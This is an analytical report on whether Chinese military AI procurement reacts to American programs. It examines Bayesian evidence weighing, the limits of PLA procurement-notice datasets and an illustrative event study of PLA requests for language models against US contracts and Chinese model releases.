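| Internal directive naming the rival's program | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |

If reaction is the true cause, the directive is only a quarter as likely to be found as the timing match. But the directive is much stronger evidence of reaction, because a common cause would very rarely produce it. The absence of a timing match weakens the case for reaction more than its presence strengthens it.

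An analyst could instead collect many timing matches. Bennett notes that weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent of one another. With these numbers, eleven independent matches would outweigh the directive. But if a single order from Beijing led eleven units to buy in the same month, their purchases count as one match, because a clue that another clue fully determines adds no information.

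The result also depends on which rival explanations are considered. Suppose domestic momentum would have produced a purchase in the same period with probability 0.2. If domestic momentum is the only rival, the timing match raises the probability of reaction from 50 percent to 80 percent. If reaction, common cause and domestic momentum all start at one-third, the match raises reaction to 50 percent and common cause to about 38 percent, and lowers domestic momentum to about 13 percent. Timing is therefore decent evidence that something outside the PLA's own plans prompted the purchase, but it does little to distinguish a reaction to the United States from a common cause.

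The 0.01 is the most doubtful figure. If officials often name the rival to justify decisions they have already made, as in the shooting-range problem, the directive might appear with probability 0.1 even under a common cause. The ratio then falls from 20 to 2, and belief rises only to 67 percent.

Nobody can measure these probabilities. Fairfield and Charman warn that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and suggest, as one option, publishing the ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds. The arithmetic is still a good check on overconfidence. Someone who starts at even odds and becomes 95 percent sure of a reaction from timing alone has in effect claimed that the timing was 19 times more likely under reaction than under the alternative, a figure few people would defend if they saw it written down.

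### When the reaction comes first

Anticipation, in which a state responds to a move that it expects, still counts as a reaction, but it defeats simple before-and-after tests.

In another invented example, China has been buying ten jammers a year and would have continued to do so. In early 2028, the United States announces a drone swarm that it will field in 2030. China buys 20 jammers in 2028, 30 in 2029, 40 in 2030 and 50 in 2031. An analyst runs an event study, which tests whether a series departs from its earlier trend after a dated event, and uses the swarm's arrival in 2030 as the event. The trend from 2027 to 2029 predicts 40 jammers in 2030 and 50 in 2031, exactly what China bought, so the estimated effect is zero. The true effect in 2030 is 30 jammers, but the baseline already includes the response that began in 2028. An analyst using a Granger test could even conclude that the jammers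 led to the swarm, because the jammers came first.

The remedy is to use the date when the rival first got news of the move. In the example, an event study centered on the 2028 announcement would detect the response. This date is usually easier to find for Chinese reactions than for American ones. The Pentagon publishes its budget requests before Congress votes on the money, so outsiders can often tell when Beijing could first have expected an American program. China usually gives less public notice of its programs. When Washington anticipates one, it may be acting on an intelligence estimate that outsiders won't see for many years, so an American reaction can look like an American initiative.

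A state may react to a forecast of its rival's move, and that forecast may be wrong, as some American projections of Soviet warheads were. An analyst then cannot date the rival's move, because it never happened.

Defenders of action-reaction can call a Chinese program a reaction if it came after the American one and an anticipation if it came before. Bennett and Checkel sensibly recommend that a researcher who changes a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence derive a new prediction from it and test that. A claim of anticipation should therefore be supported by a dated forecast and some evidence that the decision-makers believed it. Without those, a Chinese program that came first is evidence against reaction.

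### When missing evidence counts

A missing document is stronger evidence against reaction when researchers would have been likely to find it if it existed. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces searched for weapons of mass destruction for many months and questioned captured officials who would have known about them. They found none, and nearly all observers concluded that the weapons did not exist. Large programs leave paper and equipment behind, and the searchers had access to the places where they would have found them. Bennett and Checkel use the case to show that a failed search can be evidence that something does not exist, even when the people involved had reason to hide it.

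Outside researchers have no such access to the PLA. In the example with invented numbers, failing to find a directive lowered belief in reaction only from 50 percent to 45 percent, because most directives would stay secret. If the archives opened and researchers had a 90 percent chance of finding any directive that existed, failing to find one would lower belief to about 9 percent. If secrecy were perfect, failing to find one would not change belief at all.

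Traces can be missing for reasons other than secrecy. A tender exists to tell suppliers what to offer, and would seldom mention an American program even if that program were the reason for the purchase. A Chinese notice that doesn't mention the United States is therefore almost no evidence against a reaction. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) recommends working out why the people in a case would choose to leave or avoid leaving traces before judging whether a gap in the record is a problem for the theory.

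The same kind of evidence should be weighed differently in the United States and China. Pentagon officials must justify their programs to Congress, and a Chinese threat is a good justification. If a Chinese weapon had caused the Pentagon to speed up an unclassified program, someone would probably have mentioned it in testimony or a budget document. The lack of any mention therefore counts against reaction. A mention is only weak support for it, because officials would be tempted to cite China anyway. Fewer internal documents become public in China, so the lack of a mention there means little, but a leaked directive could be strong evidence.

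Bennett and Checkel also argue that when evidence is secret, it lowers the highest probability a researcher can reasonably give an explanation, however well it fits the public record. They suggest predicting what the hidden documents will show if released. Checkel did this in a study of how belonging to small groups in international organizations changed people's views. He based his predictions on interviews and public documents, and classified minutes released later confirmed them. An analyst who believes that American contracts made the PLA move faster could do the same now by writing down which Chinese schedules changed, in which month, and what reason they expect to find in the internal documents.

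## What do Chinese military procurement records show about AI in general?

The PLA publishes thousands of procurement notices a year. Researchers have found many that involve AI, mostly for small contracts, and more in 2024 than in 2023. But some of the apparent growth could come from how the PLA publishes notices and how researchers sort them.

### How the PLA buys in public

In January 2015 the PLA's General Armament Department launched a weapons procurement website. The site was meant to help private companies enter the defense market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*, and to break down barriers in procurement, according to DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015). That April the department finished its first open competitive tender on the site, worth about 90 million yuan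 ($14.5 million). Five military and civilian bidders won, at a total price "significantly below" earlier budgets, according to People's Daily Online's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less* (2015). So public tendering had domestic purposes from the start, whatever the PLA has since used it to buy.

Suppliers now bid through an online platform called the Military Procurement Network. *电子投标注意事项* (2025), a set of bidding instructions from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), requires them to obtain a digital certificate and prepare their bids with the platform's software. One purchase can produce several notices, such as an early statement of intent, a tender and an award.

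The buyers in Chinese military procurement records are often organizations other than combat units. In *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's first large study of these records, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices from about eight months of 2020. The PLA's service branches, such as the army and navy, issued only 3,726 of the 18,354 public awards for equipment. State-owned defense companies, research institutes, military academies and regional commands issued the rest. Some of what analysts call PLA procurement therefore consists of purchases by defense companies, such as a rocket manufacturer ordering parts.

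The PLA advertises openly for software to track satellites and make deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says the PLA is probably trying to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry that wouldn't otherwise hear about the work. The PLA can still withhold details. For example, the requests about targets in space were noticeably shorter than the others. Under NUDT's *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025), a request for software, only the winning supplier will receive the coding standards, after signing a confidentiality agreement.

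### From a notice to a row in a dataset

This NUDT request helps show how CSET turns notices into data, although it dates from July 2025, after the period CSET studied. It is for a teaching platform and an "intelligent data collection and analysis system". In the same month, NUDT's *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示* (2025) requested an upgrade to its graduate admissions software, including functions for choosing and dropping courses. The two notices have almost identical titles, both describing a software development project.

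*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains CSET's current method in detail. The researchers searched the notices for a long list of Chinese terms, from "neural network" and "swarm" to vaguer ones such as "Internet of Things". They then compared only the titles of the matching notices with one list of words that suggest AI and another of words that suggest something else. The AI list includes "data", "server" and "software", so if both NUDT requests contained a term from the first search, their titles would count as AI-related.

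A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then classified each notice using a written definition. The definition excluded medical systems and included anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that may enable AI, and "data collection, processing, or labeling". The intelligent data system easily fits this definition, but the model might also accept the admissions software because it processes data. A notice went into the dataset if the title check and the model both accepted it, and a person reviewed only the notices on which the two differed. The admissions software could therefore be counted as military AI without anyone having read its notice.

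For awards, the model extracted the project title, price, winner and other bids. For requests, it also translated the text into English. The researchers read a large subset of the translations and consulted the original Chinese in their analysis, but some wording remained ambiguous. In a request about satellites, for example, the Chinese word for "target" may mean an object to observe rather than one to attack, and "algorithm" may mean ordinary orbital mechanics.

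The filter can also miss real AI purchases. The non-AI list includes "construction", "equipment" and the single character for electricity, which is part of the Chinese words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a late-2022 contract that covered both building work at a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing and four Nvidia workstations. If the title mentioned only construction, the contract would enter CSET's dataset only if the language model identified the workstations as relevant and a human reviewer agreed. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips are often hidden in large orders covering many products.

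McFaul and colleagues checked a subset of the results by hand and considered them accurate, but their methodology appendix gives no error rate. Even a low error rate can distort the count if few of the records are about AI. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 notices, 200 are about AI. A filter finds 90 percent of those (180) and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other 9,800 (98), so more than a third of the 278 notices it accepts are mistakes. If the number of ordinary notices rises by half the next year, the filter wrongly accepts 147, and the AI count rises by 18 percent even though the PLA has bought no more AI.

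### What the counts show

Fedasiuk and colleagues used a simpler method for the 2020 notices. They searched the names of the 18,354 public awards for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of public awards, a share they used to estimate that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Among the contracts with a listed price, the average was $240,000, and prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data.

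Of the 2,857 awards from 2023 and 2024 in the 2025 study, 2,090 listed a value. These totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The largest suppliers were mostly state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA. But companies that reported no state ownership, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. This is what military-civil fusion is supposed to achieve, so it fits domestic momentum well, although McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy was responsible.

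The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study calls this a 16 percent increase, but its figures give 20 percent. The error may come from dividing the 210 extra awards by the 2024 total, which gives 16.8 percent, instead of the 2023 total. The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

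The comparison starts in May because the data for January to April 2023 are incomplete. McFaul and colleagues say this gap prevents definitive conclusions, but then write that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement. Their earlier caution was justified, because two eight-month totals can't show whether growth in purchases sped up and so can't support an event study. Rising purchases would also fit any of the competing explanations.

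A crackdown on procurement also took place during the 2023 part of the comparison. In July 2023, the PLA's equipment department announced an investigation into problems including "leaking information" on projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*. In October, Beijing dismissed the defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had led the department until 2022. If nervous officials delayed purchases or published fewer notices, the 2023 total was unusually low, and part of the increase in 2024 was a recovery. The crackdown could also have made units more secretive in 2024, in which case the published figures would understate the growth.

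Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 awards in eight months of 2020, and McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 in eight months of 2023, about three times as many. We can't tell from these counts how much of the increase was real, since the earlier study did not count a contract as AI just because its title mentioned software or data, and the mix of buyers was different.

Other collections of procurement records differ even more. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People’s Liberation Army* draws on a commercial database of more than 850,000 PLA procurements and reports 1,617 announcements since 2020 with "smart" or "intelligence" in the heading. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an analysis of over 3,800 military and government records, more than 540 of which named specific AI chip models.

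| Study | Period | Notices counted | What counted as AI | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | April–November 2020 | Public awards | 14 keywords, then removal by hand | 343 |
| Datenna | Since 2020 | Procurement announcements | "Smart" or "intelligence" in the heading | 1,617 |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Awards | Keyword lists, a language model and human review | 2,857 |
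| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Requests | Same method as for the awards | Over 9,000 |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | Military and government procurement records | A named model of AI chip | Over 540 |

Each of these numbers could help track change if researchers applied the same rule to the same kinds of notices for many years, but none is the correct measure of how much military AI China has.

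### What the PLA asked for

Requests describe the buyer's needs in more detail than contract awards do. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues examined had fairly small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to finish the work. None was for a major weapons system. They conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely with prototypes and probably doesn't expect every project to succeed. That is plausible, but the PLA presumably buys its most important systems through classified contracts, so the public requests would look small and experimental in any case.

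The short deadlines matter for causal tests, because a unit that can get a product within six months could respond to an American move fairly quickly. But a request appears later than the decision behind it, because someone must first identify the need, find the money and write the specifications. If a request appears a month after an American announcement, the unit may have decided to buy before the announcement.

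The requests vary widely. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, spot disease outbreaks or recognize people by how they walk. Probasco and colleagues looked mainly at command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and largely left robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

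Much of what the PLA sought has no obvious connection to the United States. It wanted portable deepfake systems for Tibet, phone-inspection tools that could detect whether the owner had been gambling, and cameras and drones to guard its bases. Its reasons for wanting software that helps commanders make decisions may also be partly domestic, since it may not trust its own officers. One request was for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, which suggests an interest in the war there. That fits both countries responding to the same event better than it fits China reacting to Washington.

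### Countering American submarines is different from countering American AI

Probasco and colleagues also found an emphasis on AI that would counter American military advantages, especially at sea and in space. The PLA requested software to recognize submarines from sonar data and to help torpedoes home in on their targets. It also wanted maps of underwater noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels and so how easily sonar can find a submarine. For space, it requested algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits and tools to interfere with satellite communications.

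These requests look like evidence of action-reaction, but much of their connection to the United States comes from the researchers' interpretation. Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA, although ocean data are also useful for fishing, shipping and weather forecasts. They link the requests to American submarines because other sources show that China worries about them. Both steps are reasonable, but the data would also be useful against the submarines of Japan or any other navy. One cyber request mentioned what was probably MISTY1, an encryption standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013, so some of the PLA's interest in foreign systems extends beyond the United States.

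If this interpretation is right and the PLA wants better sonar software because of American submarines, then it is reacting to American military power under the counterfactual definition. The submarines explain the requests far better than American AI programs do. If the Pentagon had the same submarines but no AI programs, the PLA would still want to find the submarines, and AI would still be a promising way to do it. The PLA would have much less use for the software if the United States had its AI programs but no submarines.

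Even US submarines do little to explain the timing of the 2023 and 2024 requests. The United States has had an advantage under the sea for decades, and Fedasiuk and colleagues had already found PLA units and laboratories working on undersea surveillance and autonomous vehicles in 2020. A change, such as better machine learning or a larger budget, is a more likely explanation.

The distinction is imperfect because some American undersea vehicles are unmanned and partly autonomous. One group of requests was for AI that could make three-dimensional images of small underwater targets. These targets could be mines, but if a notice showed that the target was a particular American underwater drone, it would be good evidence of a reaction to an American autonomy program.

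Reports on the 2020 contracts show how easily a product's possible use can be presented as the reason for buying it. Breaking Defense covered CSET's study under the headline *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (2021), which refers to the Pentagon's plan for how its services would fight together. The contract records listed products, suppliers and often prices, but contained little information about intended use. A jammer might well disrupt the networks that the American plan depends on, but that doesn't show the PLA bought it because of the plan.

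Fedasiuk and colleagues found Chinese research on jamming two American drone-swarm projects, LOCUST and Gremlins. This is much closer to a reaction to an American AI program, because the researchers named the systems they wanted to defeat. But Fedasiuk and colleagues did not connect this research to a purchase. The most closely related contract in their data was a $900,000 army order in October 2020 for "drone swarm targets". The army might have wanted to practice shooting down swarms, but the contract didn't make clear what the engagement would involve, and many countries besides the United States were developing swarms.

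CSET also noted that the PLA regards the United States both as a "strong enemy" and as a role model for developing AI. A list of technical requirements would not show which view led a unit to copy an American system.

### What the records leave out

About a quarter of the notices Fedasiuk and colleagues collected were classified, 14,024 as confidential and 2,270 as secret. That gives some sense of how much the public record omits, although the PLA surely also makes purchases that leave no notice researchers can find. CSET's two later datasets contain only public documents. If the PLA reacted to an American program by starting a large secret one, the public notices might show no change.

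The notices also don't show what the PLA received. The Wire China, reporting on WireScreen's research, pointed out that the records do not indicate whether restricted chips reached the military, although WireScreen's own announcement said that the PLA "has been acquiring" advanced American chips. In 2022, for example, Sitonholy, then an Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA unit, but the records don't show whether it delivered them. Awards are better evidence than requests because a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. Probasco and colleagues say their documents can't show whether the requested systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

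However, adoption isn't always necessary for studying reactions. A request may be enough to date a Chinese response to an American move, and it could also prompt an American response. Probasco and colleagues recommend, partly based on the requests, that Washington invest in deception and in defenses against Chinese sensors. If the Pentagon followed this advice, its spending would be a reaction to Chinese plans, even if the Chinese systems never worked.

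The 2026 study does not report how many requests concerned each military task or AI technique. The researchers say that counts could mislead because many requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. This is a fair reason, but readers have to trust the researchers' judgment that naval and space requests were especially common. The 2020 data show why counts would help. Fedasiuk and colleagues also described a focus on undersea systems, but only five of their 343 contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles. Several others concerned undersea mapping and sensing. Intelligent or autonomous vehicles of all kinds, mostly aircraft, accounted for 121 contracts.

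Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the 2026 study. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, though they invite questions from readers. For the 2021 study, CSET published the raw contract data, so anyone could test whether a different list of keywords changed the results.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* dates a request for a DeepSeek-linked cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions to March 2025, but the very similar notice discussed earlier is dated July 2026. Without the original documents, a reader can't tell whether these are two requests or one with a wrong date, and only the July 2026 date falls after the Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum.

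### How a new publication rule could look like an arms build-up

The number of procurement notices depends on both what the PLA buys and what it publishes. In a hypothetical example, the PLA buys 100 AI systems every quarter and at first announces 40 of the purchases, with one tender notice for each. A new rule then requires it to announce 60, with an early statement of intent and a tender notice for each. The number of notices rises from 40 to 120 a quarter, even though the PLA's plans and purchases haven't changed.

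| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems bought | 100 | 100 |
| Purchases announced | 40 | 60 |
| Requests published | 40 | 120 |

The number of requests triples, although the PLA buys the same amount as before. If the Pentagon happened to sign a large AI contract in the same quarter, an event study would show a big, sudden Chinese "response" to it.

The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *财政部关于开展政府采购意向公开工作的通知* (2020) ordered civilian government bodies to publish their procurement intentions in advance. The rule applied to central agencies and three large cities from July 2020, provincial bodies from January 2021 and lower levels of government from January 2022. A count of these notices would have risen at each stage even if no agency had bought anything extra. The rule did not cover the PLA, but CSET's 2026 dataset includes military notices of the same type, so a similar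 change in PLA practice would affect it. Including these notices also means that 9,000 requests may represent fewer than 9,000 purchases.

The PLA has also deliberately opened more work to private firms. *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* (Zhou) describes one such step, which covered research and development projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million). When a project moves from a closed list of state companies to an open tender, outside researchers can see it for the first time, even if the military had planned it for years.

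Publication schedules can create short spikes in the number of notices. When the PLA's weapons procurement site opened in 2015, it was due to release information on the first working day of each January and July. On that schedule, a batch of AI requests would appear in early January after any American announcement made in December, whether or not anyone in the PLA had noticed it. If old notices gradually disappear from the site, a researcher who downloads everything at once will find fewer old notices than recent ones and may mistake the difference for growth.

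Researchers could check for a rule change by counting notices for goods unrelated to AI, such as office furniture. If those tripled in the same quarter, the rule was probably the cause. Researchers could also follow the same units over time and count each project once, however many notices it produced. McFaul and colleagues report that AI awards were a small fraction of all military procurement documents, but monthly totals for the rest would show whether AI purchases grew faster than other purchases.

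The furniture test would fail if the PLA opened only high-technology work to private companies, because AI notices would then rise while furniture notices stayed flat. An analyst would then need to know what the rules were and when they changed, which can be hard to find out. When Xi Jinping signed new basic regulations for buying military equipment, Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez reported in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that very few details had emerged about their contents.

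## Did Chinese military requests for language models follow American contracts or Chinese model releases?

Language models offer an unusually good chance to test for action-reaction because the Pentagon's agreements with American AI companies and Chinese companies' releases of open-weight models both have known dates. A PLA unit that wants to run a model on a closed network needs an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The PLA's requests should rise after the agreements if the agreements prompted them, and after the releases if the PLA simply wanted good models that it could run itself. The few requests that researchers have dated fit the releases better, but nobody has published the monthly counts that a proper test would need.

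### The order of events

In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to intelligence and defense agencies. OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December. OpenAI's Pentagon contract became public on June 16, 2025, and the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Observers in Beijing could therefore have known by mid-June that the Pentagon was buying from a frontier lab.

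The most important Chinese release was DeepSeek's R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time, and its weights were free to download. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs give their weights away and that they charge far less than foreign competitors for access to their best products. More models have followed, including Zhipu's GLM-5, released on February 11, 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

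The dated PLA notices come from two sources. One is the House committees' November 2026 report, as described by IANS. Its notices run from October 2024 to July 2026 if the undated ones are from 2026. The notices from 2025 come from an April 2026 article by Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.

| Date | American event | Chinese model release | PLA notice |
|---|---|---|---|
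| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use | GLM-4 | |
| October 2024 | | | GLM for an office network |
| November 2024 | Meta and Anthropic open their models to defense users | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril become partners | DeepSeek-V3 | |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek-R1 | |
| March 2025 | | | DeepSeek for a cyber range in Anhui |
| May 2025 | | | Chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a research laboratory |
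| June 2025 | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | MiniMax-M1 | |
| July 2025 | Contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | |
| August 2025 | | | DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight path analysis |
| January 2026 | "AI-first" memorandum | | Servers for a command system, to run Qwen and DeepSeek |
| February 2026 | | GLM-5 | |
| May (probably 2026) | | | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax on an offline network |
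| July 2 (probably 2026) | | | DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records |
| July 10 (year uncertain) | | | DeepSeek for a cyber range |

The PLA requested GLM before Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI had announced a defense partnership, so those partnerships did not start its purchases. OpenAI's policy change and Zhipu's launch of GLM-4 both came nine months before the GLM notice, so the timing favors neither as the explanation. The March and May 2025 notices came before any of the Pentagon's contracts with the four labs, so the buyers were not reacting to those contracts unless they expected them.

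The PLA's interest in language models also predates all the American events in the table. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found articles about ChatGPT's military uses in March and April 2023 issues of the PLA's official newspaper, when OpenAI still banned military use. The articles show that the PLA was interested in an American product, but interest in ChatGPT was widespread, and the PLA would presumably have been just as interested in a similar chatbot from another country.

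The timing of the August 2025 notice makes it harder to dismiss as a response to American contracts, but the functions it requested don't point to any contract in particular. It came at least two weeks after the July contracts and at least six weeks after OpenAI's. A PLA unit can apparently move that fast, since the Anhui unit published its request for DeepSeek between six and ten weeks after R1 came out. But the August request was for translation, answering questions, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images, which almost any military would want.

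### When did the PLA publish the July 10 notice?

IANS gives no year for the cyber-range notice of July 10. In a news story from November 2026, this would normally mean July 2026, and a May notice in the same story, also without a year, supports that reading. It asked for Moonshot AI's Kimi models to run without internet access. Moonshot did not release the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K2, until July 2025, so the May notice is much more likely to be from 2026 than 2025.

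However, the wording is very close to that of the March 2025 notice, in which the Anhui unit requested a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". Both requests include "intelligent penetration" and "intelligent attack". It seems more likely that both notices belong to one project than that two unrelated units copied these phrases from one supplier's brochure. The unit may have issued a second notice because the first tender failed or because it wanted a second phase.

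A notice from July 2026 could be a reaction to the Pentagon's contracts or to its "AI-first" memorandum, but one from July 10, 2025 would predate the announcement of three of the four contracts by four days. If the two notices concern the same range, the unit had decided to build it by March 2025, so neither the contracts nor the memorandum could explain why the range exists, whatever the date of the second notice. The name of the buying unit or a project number would show whether the range is the same.

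### What Jamestown and Reuters counted

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that "dozens" of distinct procurement documents from the previous six months explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. In its own review, published in the Taipei Times, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

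Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown analyst who studied several hundred tenders, said the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this or establish whether all the products in the tenders and patents it reviewed had been built.

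Reuters also cites Jamestown as saying that DeepSeek notices "accelerated" during 2025. This is the most interesting claim in either review for a causal test, but the Jamestown report gives no monthly figures. The acceleration could have begun in February, which would fit the release of R1, or in August, which would fit the Pentagon's contracts.

Jamestown's only figure for the total number of notices is also hard to reconcile with CSET's data. Jamestown says the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen DeepSeek notices would be roughly one in 100,000. At that rate, the platform would post more notices in three days than CSET collected from about eight months of 2020. The platform may now list every small purchase, but until somebody explains the difference, the share of notices that mention DeepSeek means little.

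The ratio of twelve DeepSeek tenders to one for Qwen is more informative, despite the small numbers. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen's weights since 2023, and Qwen was good enough for many of the same jobs. If the PLA had merely concluded from American contracts that it needed language models, its units would have had no obvious reason to prefer DeepSeek so heavily. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 better explains which model they chose, though they might have bought another model if DeepSeek had not become famous.

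CSET could probably produce a better count. McFaul and Bresnick said in April 2026 that CSET would soon publish a study of the PLA's purchases of language models, based on three years of notices. The study was not among the recent publications on CSET's Reports page in early October. CSET's earlier dataset covers 2023 and 2024, and Probasco and colleagues found evidence in it that the PLA was already using language models trained on American chips. If CSET counted requests for language models by month, those two years could serve as a baseline from before R1.

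### An event study with invented numbers

With monthly counts, an analyst could fit this equation:

y = α + βt + γD + δ(t − t0)D + error

Here y is the number of PLA requests for language models in month t, and t0 is the month of the event. D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The first two terms, α + βt, describe the earlier trend and extend it past the event. The coefficient γ is the jump in the month of the event, and δ is the change in monthly growth from then on. If both are close to zero, the series shows no response to the event.

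Suppose PLA units publish one request in January 2024, and the monthly number then rises by one until it reaches 12 in December. A strong Chinese model comes out at the start of January 2025. The units publish 19 requests that month, and the monthly number then grows by three instead of one. The Pentagon signs its contracts at the start of July 2025, and the monthly number keeps growing by three. The last column of the table shows requests from police forces, hospitals and local governments, which are discussed later.

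| Month | Forecast from the 2024 trend | PLA requests | Requests from police, hospitals and local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2024 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| January 2025 | 13 | 19 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 18 | 34 | 68 |
| July 2025 | 19 | 37 | 74 |
| December 2025 | 24 | 52 | 104 |

With January 2025 as the event, the equation fits perfectly. Requests grow by one a month beforehand (β = 1), jump by six at the event (γ = 6), and then grow by two more each month than they did before (δ = 2).

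Now suppose that another analyst considers only the contracts, using July 2025 as the event and ignoring January. The best straight line through the first 18 months is too shallow, because it averages the slow growth of 2024 with the faster growth of early 2025. It predicts about 31 requests in July, but the units publish 37. The analyst finds a jump of 5.9 requests and extra growth of 1.1 a month. The jump passes a standard significance test (p ≈ 0.03), even though the contracts had no effect in this example.

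The analyst can fix this by putting both events into one equation, each with its own γ and δ. Both of July's estimates then come out at zero. But this only works if the analyst knows about every important event, and the real July 2025 had several close together. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, three days before the Pentagon announced its contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI. New versions of Qwen and GLM followed later that month. Even if PLA requests did jump that summer, monthly totals could not show whether the buyers were responding to the Pentagon contracts or to Kimi K2.

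The analyst should count requests for any language model, including requests that name no model. A count of notices that name DeepSeek was bound to jump in early 2025, because hardly any unit would have asked for it by name before it became famous. If units that would have ordered GLM ordered DeepSeek instead, the jump would not mean that the PLA wanted more language models. Identifying the relevant requests takes some reading because, as Haver points out, Chinese sources often just write "large model", a term that also covers systems that generate nothing.

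The date of the event is uncertain too. R1 came out on January 20, so January's count mostly reflects the weeks before it, and D should switch on in February. Some buyers may also hear about a model before its release and request it early. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, and they had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

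### Police, hospitals and local governments

If the real data show a jump in early 2025, a good way to test whether rivalry contributed much is to compare military requests with those from Chinese buyers who can use the same models but have no reason to respond to the Pentagon. If police forces, hospitals and local governments increased their requests at the same time and by the same proportion, the supply of good models explains more of the jump than rivalry does.

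In the invented series, these buyers publish exactly twice as many requests as the PLA every month, so half their total predicts the PLA's requests without any information about the Pentagon. If PLA requests had reached 43 in July 2025 while the other buyers stayed at 74, the PLA would have published six more than expected. Those six would need a military explanation, which could be the American contracts, a new PLA budget or an order from Beijing.

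Nobody has published counts comparing how closely Chinese military requests followed American contracts and Chinese model releases, but other Chinese institutions took up DeepSeek at about the same time as the PLA. Huanqiu's *AI一体机市场“狂飙”,国产大模型落地引领市场新潮流* describes a rush of servers sold with a language model already installed, starting in February 2025. Local governments across the country announced that they had put DeepSeek on their own machines, and finance, health care and energy companies did the same. Lenovo cut the starting price to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) and the installation time to a few hours. Huanqiu attributes the boom to cheaper deployment and strict data security rules. A military unit that can't send its files to an outside company would want these servers for the same reasons.

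The PLA's early uses of language models were often ordinary. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a March 23, 2025 South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek in non-combat roles. One PLA hospital had authorized a version of DeepSeek's R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The Independent noted that hospitals across China were also adopting DeepSeek, so the military hospital's use of it is very weak evidence of a reaction to the United States.

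The Independent also mentioned the People's Armed Police, but this force should not be in the comparison group because it answers to the same military commission as the PLA. Ordinary police are a better choice. Jamestown found that ordinary police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents, but were also trying it out for video surveillance and for combining case data.

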